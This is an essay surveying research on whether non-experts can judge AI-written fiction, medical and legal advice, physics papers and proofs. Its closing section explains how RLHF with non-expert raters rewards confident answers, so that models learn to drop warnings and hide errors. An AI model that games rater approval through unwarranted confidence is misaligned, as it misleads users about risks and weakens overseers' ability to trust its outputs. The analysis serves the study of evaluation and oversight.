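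The style comparisons offer some support for the first view. Judges had the original author's passage in front of them, so the task tested perception as well as taste. Lay readers split almost evenly between the prompted imitations and the human ones. The trained writers chose the human ones 71% of the time and mostly agreed with one another, so the human imitations probably had a real resemblance to the original that the lay readers missed.

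Lay readers also chose the machine's passages for quality more often after fine-tuning, 70% of the time instead of 57%. Both groups moved in the same direction, and the gap between them shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12. They seem to share some standards, which the trained writers apply more strictly. If lay readers had simply wanted the clichés and explanations that trained writers object to, removing these should have made the passages less attractive to them.

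But the trained writers' agreement does not prove that they were right. Creative-writing courses teach people to notice certain faults, so students from different programmes may agree because they learned the same rules. The lay readers had no shared training that could make them agree. Clichés are also tiresome mainly to people who have met them many times. If a phrase moves someone who reads three novels a year, it has worked for that reader, and it seems odd to call the reader mistaken for not having read more.

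The remaining gap is harder to explain as an error. Pangram detected almost no trace of AI in the fine-tuned passages, yet lay readers still favoured them more than the trained writers did. The lay readers may have missed subtler faults, or they may have cared more about clarity, which would fit the explanation that AI poetry is popular because it is easy to understand. Il Foglio quotes Cameron Jones, of the Turing-test experiments, as saying that language models learn to be "average, inoffensive and accommodating", and so can appeal to almost everyone. Many readers may want that from a story they read to relax, even if an MFA workshop would criticise it heavily.

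The evidence so far fits a mix of the two views. Lay readers probably miss some things they would care about if they noticed them, and probably care less than writers do about other things.

Which view is right doesn't matter for some purposes. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether AI imitations could harm the market for the books the models learned from, which is one of the questions American courts ask about fair use of copyrighted work. Imitations that take sales from those books harm that market even if the buyers have poor taste. Actual sales are less encouraging for AI than the blind tests. Holloway describes another study by Chakrabarty, of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. Possible reasons include worse plots, less promotion and buyers' suspicion of AI.

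### Evidence that would separate the two views

Researchers could teach randomly chosen lay readers to notice clichés and needless explanation, then test them on new, unlabelled pairs. If these readers moved towards the trained writers' choices and still held to them months later, that would support the error view. But they might only have adopted their teacher's taste, so a second group should hear an equally confident case for clear, direct prose that states its themes openly. If each group moved towards what it was taught, the lessons would have changed readers' tastes without correcting an error.

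Having lay readers read more of the machine's fiction would also help. A style that pleases for 450 words may become irritating over ten stories, as the same phrases and neat endings recur. If lay readers came to like the fiction less as they read more of it, the trained writers would have recognised early what others take longer to notice. If they kept enjoying it, a difference in taste would be more likely.

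The expert panel could also include people who never attended a writing programme, such as romance editors, booksellers and critics from other countries. If they rejected the same prompted passages as the MFA writers, that verdict would be harder to dismiss as a taste learned in writing programmes.

The judges had to give reasons for their choices, so researchers could sort the reasons lay readers gave for choosing prompted passages. Readers who called a passage original when it was full of stock phrases had probably missed something, while those who chose it because it was easy to follow may have known what they liked.

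## Medical and legal answers judged by the public

Wrong advice about a sick child or an eviction can harm a reader who acts on it, while preferring a machine's short story to a novelist's does little harm. Most people who ask for medical or legal advice can say whether they trust it but lack the expertise to judge whether it is correct.

### GPT-3's answers to patients

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patients' questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online healthcare platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if it had no "no" votes and at most two "maybe" votes, and as low accuracy if most of its votes were "maybe" or "no". By this standard, 56% of the answers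 were high accuracy and 44% low.

"Low accuracy" is a harsh label for some of these answers, since an answer with one "yes" and three "maybe" votes fell into that group. The physicians also rated how complete and how strong the answers were, but not how dangerous, so Shekar and colleagues go beyond what they measured when they write that people would follow "potentially harmful" advice.

The lay judges were 300 people recruited online, 100 for each of three experiments. Each person read ten questions with one answer each, drawn from a pool of 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy answers by GPT-3 and 30 low-accuracy ones by GPT-3. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They correctly identified the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones. They made nearly 1,000 guesses,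 so any real skill must have been slight. Their confidence averaged almost 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

In the second experiment, other people rated the answers without being told where they came from. They said whether each answer was valid and gave the other ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Answers | Called valid | Trust | Would follow the advice | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
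| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.58 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 | 3.97 |

The readers trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more than the doctors' answers, and the low-accuracy ones about as much. The differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance. Readers may have noticed something wrong with the low-accuracy answers, since they called slightly fewer of them valid. But they still called 87% of them valid, so their judgement would have done little to protect them.

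The medical readers preferred GPT-3's answers but attributed only about half of them to doctors. Porter and Machery's poetry readers tended to attribute the poems they liked to people. If the medical readers had done the same, they would have attributed most of GPT-3's answers to doctors. The preferences and the guesses about authorship came from different people in separate experiments, so we can't check whether any one reader's preference influenced their guess.

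GPT-3 may have had an advantage because the doctors wrote in a hurry. One patient asked how an American football player should tape his fingers to prevent injury. The doctor's reply has misspellings and run-on sentences, but it warns that tape that rolls up can cut off circulation. GPT-3's reply is tidier but leaves out the warning, and a reader could easily prefer it without noticing the omission.

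In another case, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but this was "not guaranteed". GPT-3's answer probably sounds more careful to someone who doesn't know the cause.

### Physicians who did not know the source

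The four physicians who sorted GPT-3's answers knew that an AI had written them. Three of them also rated the doctors' answers, again knowing the source, and scored the AI answers much lower than the doctors' for accuracy. Shekar and colleagues then gave both sets, without saying who had written what, to six other physicians, who found no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness.

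This makes the paper's title hard to accept as it stands. If specialists who don't know the source rate GPT-3's answers about as highly as the doctors', lay readers who do the same are not obviously trusting GPT-3 too much. Some of the doctors' answers might also have counted as low accuracy by the standard Shekar and colleagues applied to GPT-3. But the blind ratings covered all 150 AI answers, so they don't show that the low-accuracy group was as good as the doctors' work. A difference that is not statistically significant may also be real but too small for the experiment to detect.

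The two groups consisted of different physicians, so differences in individual strictness may explain some of the disagreement. Shekar and colleagues attribute it to bias against AI, which is probably at least part of the reason. Having the same physicians rate some answers blind and others with the source shown would have separated the two explanations more clearly.

Labels had less effect on the public. In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told people that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI. People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more under the "doctor" label, but the label had no measurable effect on their trust in the low-accuracy ones.

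### Legal advice from lawyers and from ChatGPT

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, separated authorship from preference more clearly. They wrote 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, based on ones people had asked on Reddit. Three lawyers, one specialising in each area, wrote short answers to the questions in their area, and ChatGPT-4o answered all 18. In three experiments, 288 adults living in the UK judged the answers.

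In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers by lawyers and nine by ChatGPT. They rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Half of them knew who had written each answer. The second experiment repeated the test with 78 new people, none of whom knew who had written the answers.

| Condition | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment | 7.23 | 6.74 |
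| Source hidden, second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |

When people did not know the source, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's legal advice than on lawyers' advice, and Schneiders and colleagues found this again when they repeated the experiment. The difference was small, a quarter to half a point on a nine-point scale, and people were fairly willing to act on either kind of advice. When people knew the source, the difference was not statistically significant. This does not prove that labels remove the preference, because the evidence that they changed it at all is weak.

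In the third experiment, 110 other people rated the same answers from 1 ("Definitely LLM generated") to 6 ("Definitely lawyer generated"). Schneiders and colleagues summarised the ratings as an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen answer by a lawyer higher than a randomly chosen answer by ChatGPT, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. The judges averaged 0.59, which is clearly better than chance but far from reliable.

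The public on average preferred ChatGPT's answers, so a judge who guessed the author by assuming that lawyers give better advice should have scored below 0.5. These judges scored above 0.5, so they must have used some other clue. Their success also shows that people can prefer ChatGPT's answers without mistaking them for a lawyer's. As in the medical study, though, nobody both gave a preference and guessed the author for the same text.

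Three of ChatGPT's 18 answers began with words such as "As a lawyer". Schneiders and colleagues removed these openings for the third experiment but not for the first two, where they may have made ChatGPT's advice more persuasive. The openings are unlikely to explain the whole preference for ChatGPT's advice in those two experiments. If the other 15 answers had no advantage over the lawyers', these three would have had to lead by about one and a half points in one experiment and three points in the other.

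Ease of reading doesn't explain the preference well either. ChatGPT's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against the lawyers' 170, but a standard formula rated them harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have taken complicated language as a sign of quality. They also note that lawyers hedge, partly because a client could sue them, while language models tend to sound sure. For example, the lawyer who answered a question about a tenant's dog set out a possible argument but called it hard to make, an honest answer that gives little encouragement to someone facing eviction.

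### Whether the preferred advice was right

Schneiders and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the advice, so we cannot say whether people were wrong to prefer ChatGPT's. In some cases, ChatGPT and the lawyer clearly disagreed. One person wanted to put up a coloured metal fence, but the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT cited two planning laws and advised complying with the council. The lawyer said that a fence within the legal height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its colour or material unless the property is a listed building or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, people who followed ChatGPT's advice could give up a fence they were entitled to build.

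Both answers name real legislation and sound competent. A reader needs to know the planning rules, or look them up, to choose between the answers based on their content.

In *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) asked ten experts to judge chatbot answers from the early months of ChatGPT. The experts, whose fields ranged from toxicology and radiology to opera and ballroom dancing, each wrote ten questions about their own subject. ChatGPT and YouChat, a chatbot built for web search, answered all of them. The experts rated coherence at 4.5 out of 5 on average, but their accuracy ratings varied much more. They put 111 of the 200 answers in the top two categories for accuracy and 38 in the bottom two.

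The experts' comments describe faults that a lay reader would have had trouble finding:

- The toxicologist asked about one type of acidosis, a build-up of acid in the body, and ChatGPT listed the causes of another type. The list could look perfectly sensible to someone who didn't know that doctors distinguish the two.
- YouChat described the wrong dance after confusing the waltz with the Viennese waltz.
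- ChatGPT said that the American Thyroid Association recommends a biopsy for any thyroid nodule larger than one centimetre. The association does not recommend this for all such nodules.
- ChatGPT gave a definite answer about dialysis for lithium poisoning, on which toxicologists do not fully agree.

The last fault is probably the hardest for an outsider to notice, because the answer may contain no false statements. A reader has to know what experts in the field think to see that the answer is too confident.

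Any attentive reader might notice other faults, even without specialist knowledge. When asked whether the opera singer Maria Callas was American, ChatGPT said no and then said she was born in New York. Specialists can miss faults too. In one answer, YouChat cited a journal article that nobody could find, yet the neuroscientist rated the answer completely accurate.

Peskoff and Stewart had no lay judges, so their conclusion that non-experts would struggle to find the errors is an inference, though a reasonable one. Their experts also applied different standards, and ten people cannot represent ten fields. The experts graded the answers in the first half of 2023, so the error rate is now only of historical interest. The kinds of error still help us understand what a lay reader can miss, even if current models make them less often.

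### When the machine is right more often

Newer systems can be much more accurate than the doctors they are compared with. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* comparing a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Lapid (2026) explains in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that the system uses a language model to simulate a panel of clinicians. The panel decides what to ask about the patient and which tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as results arrive.

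According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the test included 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system, correctly diagnosed 83% of them. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

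In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticized an earlier version of the study because it included only 21 physicians, who had no textbooks or colleagues to consult. The later figures show that references helped but closed less than a quarter of the gap. The physicians still worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally bring in specialists for such cases. The cases were also simulations, so the scores don't measure whether patients would recover sooner.

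Suppose a patient with one of these hard cases gets one diagnosis from MAI-DxO and another from a generalist physician with references, and cannot assess either. If exactly one is right, it is probably the system's. If the two make mistakes independently, the system is right and the physician wrong in 0.83 × 0.64 = 53% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.17 × 0.36 = 6%. When exactly one diagnosis is right, it would then be the system's about 90% of the time. Even if all the system's mistakes fell on cases the physician got right, the figure would be 79%.

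The patient would therefore do well to follow the system even without understanding its reasoning. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes such a choice. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected the drugs were not working, while an AI model that had scanned the records suspected heart inflammation linked to the patient's history of lupus. The model was right, but the patient's family could hardly have worked that out by comparing the two explanations.

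The system's record on similar cases, rather than how its answer reads, justifies following it. Readers of GPT-3's answers had no such record to go on, yet they accepted nearly nine in ten of the low-accuracy ones. People who trust any fluent medical answer will be right more often as models improve, but they will be just as trusting when a model is wrong or when they switch to a worse one. A good score applies only to the system and the kind of case that researchers tested, so MAI-DxO's results are not a reason to trust a cheap chatbot on drug doses.

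### Lay judges of newer answers

Studies with more recent models suggest that the public still has trouble ranking medical answers by accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians rated the models clearly differently, with ChatGPT the most accurate and the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, so someone choosing the clearest answer might have picked a worse one. The ten laypeople, whose average age was about 25, are too few to represent the public.

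Lay judges look slightly better in a larger study. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, had 115 people evaluate 15 chatbot scenarios about five common health problems, varying the accuracy and tone of the advice and whether it came with a disclaimer. The participants could partly tell accurate advice from inaccurate. Lay knowledge probably helps most with common problems, since many adults know something about treating a fever but almost none know about types of acidosis.

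People often prefer the AI's answers in these newer studies too. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients in several countries rated ChatGPT's answers 0.70 points higher on a seven-point scale than text from hospital websites. Many praised its more detailed explanations. In *Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners’ medical questions*, 68% of 201 participants preferred ChatGPT's answers to a vet's. Only 58 were members of the public, while 43 were vets and many others were veterinary students, so inexperience alone can't easily explain the preference.

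Specialists sometimes agree that the AI's answer is better. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists rated an AI answer more accurate and more comprehensive than a human one. The AI's answer was about 290 words long and the human's about 55, so the AI had far more room to be comprehensive. Answers of equal length would have been a fairer test of knowledge, although a patient may reasonably want the longer answer.

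In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, physicians outperformed ChatGPT, according to the paper's title. The least experienced evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers 69 times out of 70, and the two more experienced groups did so every time. They probably didn't need knowledge of medicines to do this, since the chatbot's answers were typically more than twice as long as the physicians'. Shekar's lay readers, who could not recognise GPT-3, compared answers of similar length.

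The experiments give people a complete question and ask them to rate the reply. Outside an experiment, people have to write the question themselves and may not know which facts matter. *LexPilot* (2026) reports that laypeople asking about Chinese civil cases often left out essential details. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 frequently responded with generic advice that ignored the missing details, or predicted the verdict straight away. Someone who doesn't know that a detail matters will not notice that the model should have asked for it. The traffic lawyer in the British experiment, by contrast, began by pointing out that the question left it unclear whether the father had been driving a car.

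People also seem to do little checking before they act. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines Reddit posts by people who had used AI legal advice for their own problems. Other users sometimes found errors in the advice or objected that it was too confident, but far more often the posters reported no verification. Some may have checked without mentioning it. Posters who asked other users had a chance to learn of mistakes they could not have found by rereading the answer.

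## Scientific papers and proofs judged from outside the speciality

Scientists usually decide whether to read a new paper before they judge whether it is right. They leave most papers unread, because nobody has time to read everything published even in a narrow field. Specialists make this choice quickly, but an outsider may not realise there is a choice to make.

### A paper that ten physicists declined to study

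In late 2010, a physicist sent Harry Collins a paper arguing that the world's largest gravitational-wave detectors, part of a billion-dollar search, could not work. These detectors, including LIGO's, look for tiny changes in laser light that travels through a vacuum. According to the paper, a gravitational wave would affect the light only if the light passed through a suitable material. The author, whom Collins calls John Clapham, worked in the physics department of an established university and had published the paper in the journal *Progress in Physics*. One gravitational-wave physicist described it as "professionally done", with good text and clear figures.

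*Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (Collins, 2014) uses Clapham's paper to study how specialists decide what to ignore. Collins emailed the paper and a questionnaire to twelve gravitational-wave physicists, and ten answered. His earlier working paper, *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, gives their replies in detail. None of the ten intended to study Clapham's paper further, and only two would ask anyone else about it. Two had heard of the journal, and one had heard of Clapham.

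Their reasons had little to do with the equations.

| Ground for ignoring the paper | What a reader needs to know to use it |
|---|---|
| The style is odd, with an abstract that protests too much | How physicists in the field normally write |
| The journal, author and paper are unfamiliar | Which names a specialist ought to recognise |
| The author has achieved little | What counts as an achievement in the field |
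| The author and the journal mostly cite themselves and each other | How much self-citation is normal |
| The paper attacks relativity, an argument that most physicists gave up on decades ago | That specialists consider the matter closed |

One senior theorist said that calculations done some years earlier were enough to dismiss the paper on technical grounds alone. But those calculations relied on assumptions that Clapham was challenging.

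Collins calls the knowledge in the right-hand column tacit. Outsiders who have never heard of *Progress in Physics* can't infer anything from that, because they haven't heard of most other physics journals either. Even after decades among these physicists, Collins could use only the last ground in the table. A simple rule about self-citation would not help, since one respondent pointed out that Collins's own paper on the survey cited its author about as often as Clapham's did. A very experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags".

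Specialists can also recognise signs of a paper's standing that outsiders don't know exist. Physicists post most of their papers on a server called arXiv before journals publish them. In *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*, Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016) explain that arXiv's moderators divert work they take less seriously to a category called General Physics. At the time, about 30 papers a month went there, and about 3,500 went to the specialist physics categories. Physicists know what the category means, but arXiv did not explain it on its site. Clapham's 40 most recent papers on the server were all in General Physics, but a member of the public would have taken them for ordinary research.

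The survey has two weaknesses. Collins asked about the journal and the author before asking why the physicists would not read on, which may have prompted them to mention reputation. The survey also did not include an ordinary paper by an unknown author for comparison. One respondent had about 800 papers waiting in a folder and might have declined to read such a paper too. Still, some respondents called Clapham's paper the work of a crank, which is a much stronger objection than being too busy to read it.

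They did not claim to have proved Clapham wrong, and one mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. Whether a paper is correct and whether it is worth a specialist's time are separate questions, and specialists can get either wrong.

Collins's other example shows why the first question matters outside physics. In 1999 the South African president Thabo Mbeki refused to provide AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her child. Mbeki told parliament that the drug was dangerous according to a large scientific literature, and urged members to read it on the internet. Such papers did exist, and someone who read only the papers would have thought scientists still disagreed. But according to Collins, mainstream scientists had almost no disagreement left about giving the drug to pregnant women for a short time.

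### Whether language models can recognise a fringe paper

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, retell the Clapham study to argue that language models lack the physicists' grounds for ignoring a paper. Physicists learn what to ignore mostly by talking to each other, first as students and later in small groups of specialists. Much of what they know at the frontier of their field is shared only in conversation for some time before anyone writes it down. Language models learn from written text and take no part in these conversations.

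Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach the same verdicts from text alone, because fringe ideas may carry little weight in the written record. They reply that physicists would not want such statistics to replace their judgement. Every new idea is rare at first, so a rule that rejected rare ideas would also reject good new ones.

This argument is based on how physicists decide, and Collins and Thorne did not test any model on Clapham's paper. They did ask 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all gave the mainstream answer. But that question is so widely discussed that the answers are weak evidence of how a model would treat an obscure paper on interferometers.

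More of the relevant information is also public than the argument implies. Some of Collins's respondents looked up Clapham or the journal online before answering. A model with web search could find the journal's declaration against the "censorship" of dissenting scientists, and Clapham's long list of papers in General Physics. A model trained on much of the physics literature may also be a better judge of normal citation habits than most non-physicists. To test this, someone could give models a mixture of fringe and mainstream papers by little-known authors, ask which a busy specialist should read, and compare the answers with specialists' own choices.

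The closest experiment so far is about answers to questions. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) used papers from viXra, a server for work outside the mainstream. The two physicists on the team chose ten papers about gravitational waves and ten about the fine-structure constant, a number in atomic physics that experiments can measure but no theory predicts. The team uploaded each set to a separate customised version of ChatGPT 5.1 and instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work.

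The physicists then gave the answers to eleven questions marks out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, and the customised versions between 0 and 2. One question was whether the fine-structure constant can be derived from the most efficient ways of packing objects together. The customised version said yes, though physicists know of no such connection.

Collins and colleagues report that the non-physicists on the team could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without help. They tested no other lay judges, and the physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the fringe papers, so they probably knew which answers were which. The claim about non-physicists is also hard to believe of Collins, who has twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist. One fringe answer said that LIGO's signals were not ripples in spacetime, which Collins would surely have noticed.

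The customised versions repeated fringe physics because their instructions told them to, so their low marks don't show that models are easily fooled. Without those instructions, ChatGPT followed the mainstream. Collins and colleagues also asked several models to write up a fictional LIGO detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models objected that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none pointed out that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy system. These failures are better evidence for Collins and Thorne's view, since the models had to notice the errors themselves.

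### Original thought and the results of 2026

Collins and Thorne also make the stronger claim that language models have reached PhD level at searching the literature but not at original thought. They think models seem to get cleverer because people keep writing down answers for them to learn from.

Collins and Thorne's own test is a variation on a well-known puzzle. A game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. The host opens another box, revealing a goat, and lets the contestant switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat might be more useful than a car. In April 2025, all 20 models they asked recommended switching. Fourteen people replied to the same question, and the ten whose answers they kept all considered that the contestant might want the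 goat.

The difference is large, but the models are old and the puzzle has little to do with research. Collins and Thorne also predicted that models would soon get the puzzle right because people would discuss it online, so they would not count a later success as evidence against their view.

Problems whose answers nobody has published are a better test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 of these, collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring speciality considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Without web access it got 46 right. No other model solved the one problem it missed with web access.

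One problem required a calculation about black holes in four-dimensional spacetime, similar to one in a published paper that used five dimensions. Suvrat Raju, who had co-written that paper, needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. A specialist would have noticed this easily, but most other readers would have seen real formulas from a real paper, followed by a plausible number.

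The specialists also made mistakes. Chandra and colleagues initially thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several more problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the model's answers were correct. Anyone who had relied on the original solutions would have marked correct answers as wrong, as Collins did with the physicists' answers about underground detectors.

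Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another collection of theoretical physics problems, warns that a matching number does not prove that the argument behind it is valid. Two errors can cancel out, for example. Luck can't explain 49 correct answers that are hard to guess, but someone reading a single derivation still can't be sure every step is sound.

Chandra and colleagues describe these calculations as "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to a slightly new case, so it would be a stretch to call them original thought. They write that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own and lack "taste". When asked to suggest new problems, agents concentrate on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. This is an impression from experience, which they did not measure.

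Physicists working with a model have achieved more. Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports what it calls a significant discovery by Andrew Strominger and other physicists using a version of ChatGPT. Strominger had found that earlier versions gave clever-sounding answers that did not stand up to scrutiny.

The strongest evidence against Collins and Thorne comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. This was one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found such a blow-up. Chandra and colleagues mention other open problems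 that agents have solved, in some cases for people with no formal training in mathematics. These answers were not in the published literature, so the models cannot simply have looked them up.

Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics is "hypernormal", their term for fields where researchers agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They accept that computers can contribute to such fields, and mathematicians agree almost completely about what counts as a proof. But a proof that is routine to check can still be very hard to find, and generations of mathematicians had failed to find this one. If a field becomes hypernormal whenever a machine succeeds in it, no result could count against the claim. The reply works better for the choice of problem, because people had decided that Navier–Stokes was worth solving.

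### What a proof checker tells a reader

OpenAI also published its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, a computer language for mathematics. A Lean file contains the definitions, the theorem and the steps of the proof, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Someone who can't understand the proof can therefore still know that the conclusion follows from the formal statement. This check has a great advantage over the signs Collins's physicists used, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone has heard of the author.

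A checker could have confirmed that the conclusion of Clapham's paper followed from its assumptions about light, but this would not have settled the dispute, because the physicists rejected those assumptions.

Even in pure mathematics, somebody has to check that the formal statement matches the author's claim. Suppose someone announces a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the file mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd", the theorem is trivial, and Lean will correctly accept the proof. A reader who looks only at the theorem's name will miss the error.

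Goldbach's conjecture takes one line to state, but the Yang–Mills problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, depends on far more definitions. Yang–Mills theories describe forces between particles, including the strong nuclear force. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the problem, requires a proof that a "non-trivial" quantum version of the theory exists for every symmetry group of a certain kind. "Exists" means that the theory satisfies a list of accepted axioms. The proof must also show that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Without the word "non-trivial", the problem would be much easier, because theories in which the particles never interact would be allowed.

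In July 2025, Washburn, a newcomer from outside academia, asked Lean users for feedback on a proof of the whole Yang–Mills prize problem. *New Member* (Washburn, 2025) described 9,250 lines of code with no added axioms and no "sorry", the word Lean users type in place of a missing step. The proof used Washburn's own framework, Recognition Science. Even if the file was as Washburn described it, a reader would still have to check that its definitions match what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. The final theorem refers to a condition called "is_pure_su3_ym", but Lean uses only the definition behind that name. The name also mentions just one symmetry group, SU(3), while the prize problem covers many.

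Specialists and proof checkers such as Lean make up for each other's weaknesses. A specialist could overlook a mistake deep inside a long proof, while Lean could accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. A checker also saves specialists a great deal of work, because they can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement. Judging those for Yang–Mills theory would still require deep knowledge of quantum field theory, so the public depends on specialists for this smaller task.

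Readers of the Navier–Stokes announcement also had reason to check exactly what OpenAI had proved. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published version narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not. Credit for the work was also disputed. Two human researchers had been working on the problem when OpenAI gave it to its agents, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described questions over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. To settle such a dispute, someone would have to compare drafts and dates, and recognise an old idea in a new form. Lean can list the axioms and earlier theorems that a proof uses, but it does not record where the ideas came from.

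### A limit on submissions

When AI makes papers quick to write, specialists have to spend more time deciding which to read. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, nearly twice as many as in September 2024. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and that AI has put it in doubt. Since October 1, arXiv has limited each person to two papers a month. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

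Earlier filters on arXiv depended on who the author was. From 2004, newcomers needed the endorsement of established authors. Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo also thought that the server's preferred format, LaTeX, kept some amateurs out because it was hard to master. Chatbots have largely removed that obstacle by producing LaTeX on request. The new limit involves no judgement of the author or the work, so even a careful specialist with three good papers has to wait.

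Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is fitting the pace of science to the hours its volunteer moderators have available. This is a real drawback, especially as rejected papers count towards the limit. But posting more papers helps little if nobody has time to read them, and the physicist with 800 papers in a folder had that problem years before ChatGPT. The limit may also have less effect than either side expects, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. telescoper (2026) predicts that large collaborations will get around it by taking turns to submit.

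## Ratings by non-experts in AI training, and aids for such raters

Companies that train language models need far more human judgements than specialists have time to give, so they have often relied on raters with no special knowledge of the subject. A model trained to get high ratings from them may learn their mistakes.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

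1. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The first model writes many new answers, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model takes the raters' place in the third step because people could not read answers fast enough.

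Suppose a patient asks whether two medicines are safe together. Answer A says yes. Answer B says they usually are, but one can make the other build up in the blood, so the patient should ask a pharmacist about the dose. B is right, and a pharmacist would choose it. A rater who can't check either claim might well prefer A because it is clear and B hedges.

If 70 out of 100 such raters choose A, the reward model learns to score A higher. In the most common version, if A scores *a* and B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a rater will choose A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). A probability of 70% means that A scores about 0.85 higher than B. The calculation doesn't record why the raters chose A or whether A was true. After thousands of similar comparisons, the reward model gives high scores to confident answers, and the first model learns to leave out the warning.

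Trusting confident answers becomes less reliable as more raters do it, because RLHF rewards confidence whether or not it is justified. Before RLHF, trusting confidence may have been sensible, if the model hedged mainly when it was uncertain.

### Errors that raters miss in confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is the best-known test of this weakness. The researchers had models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Online raters marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

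| Instruction to the model | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

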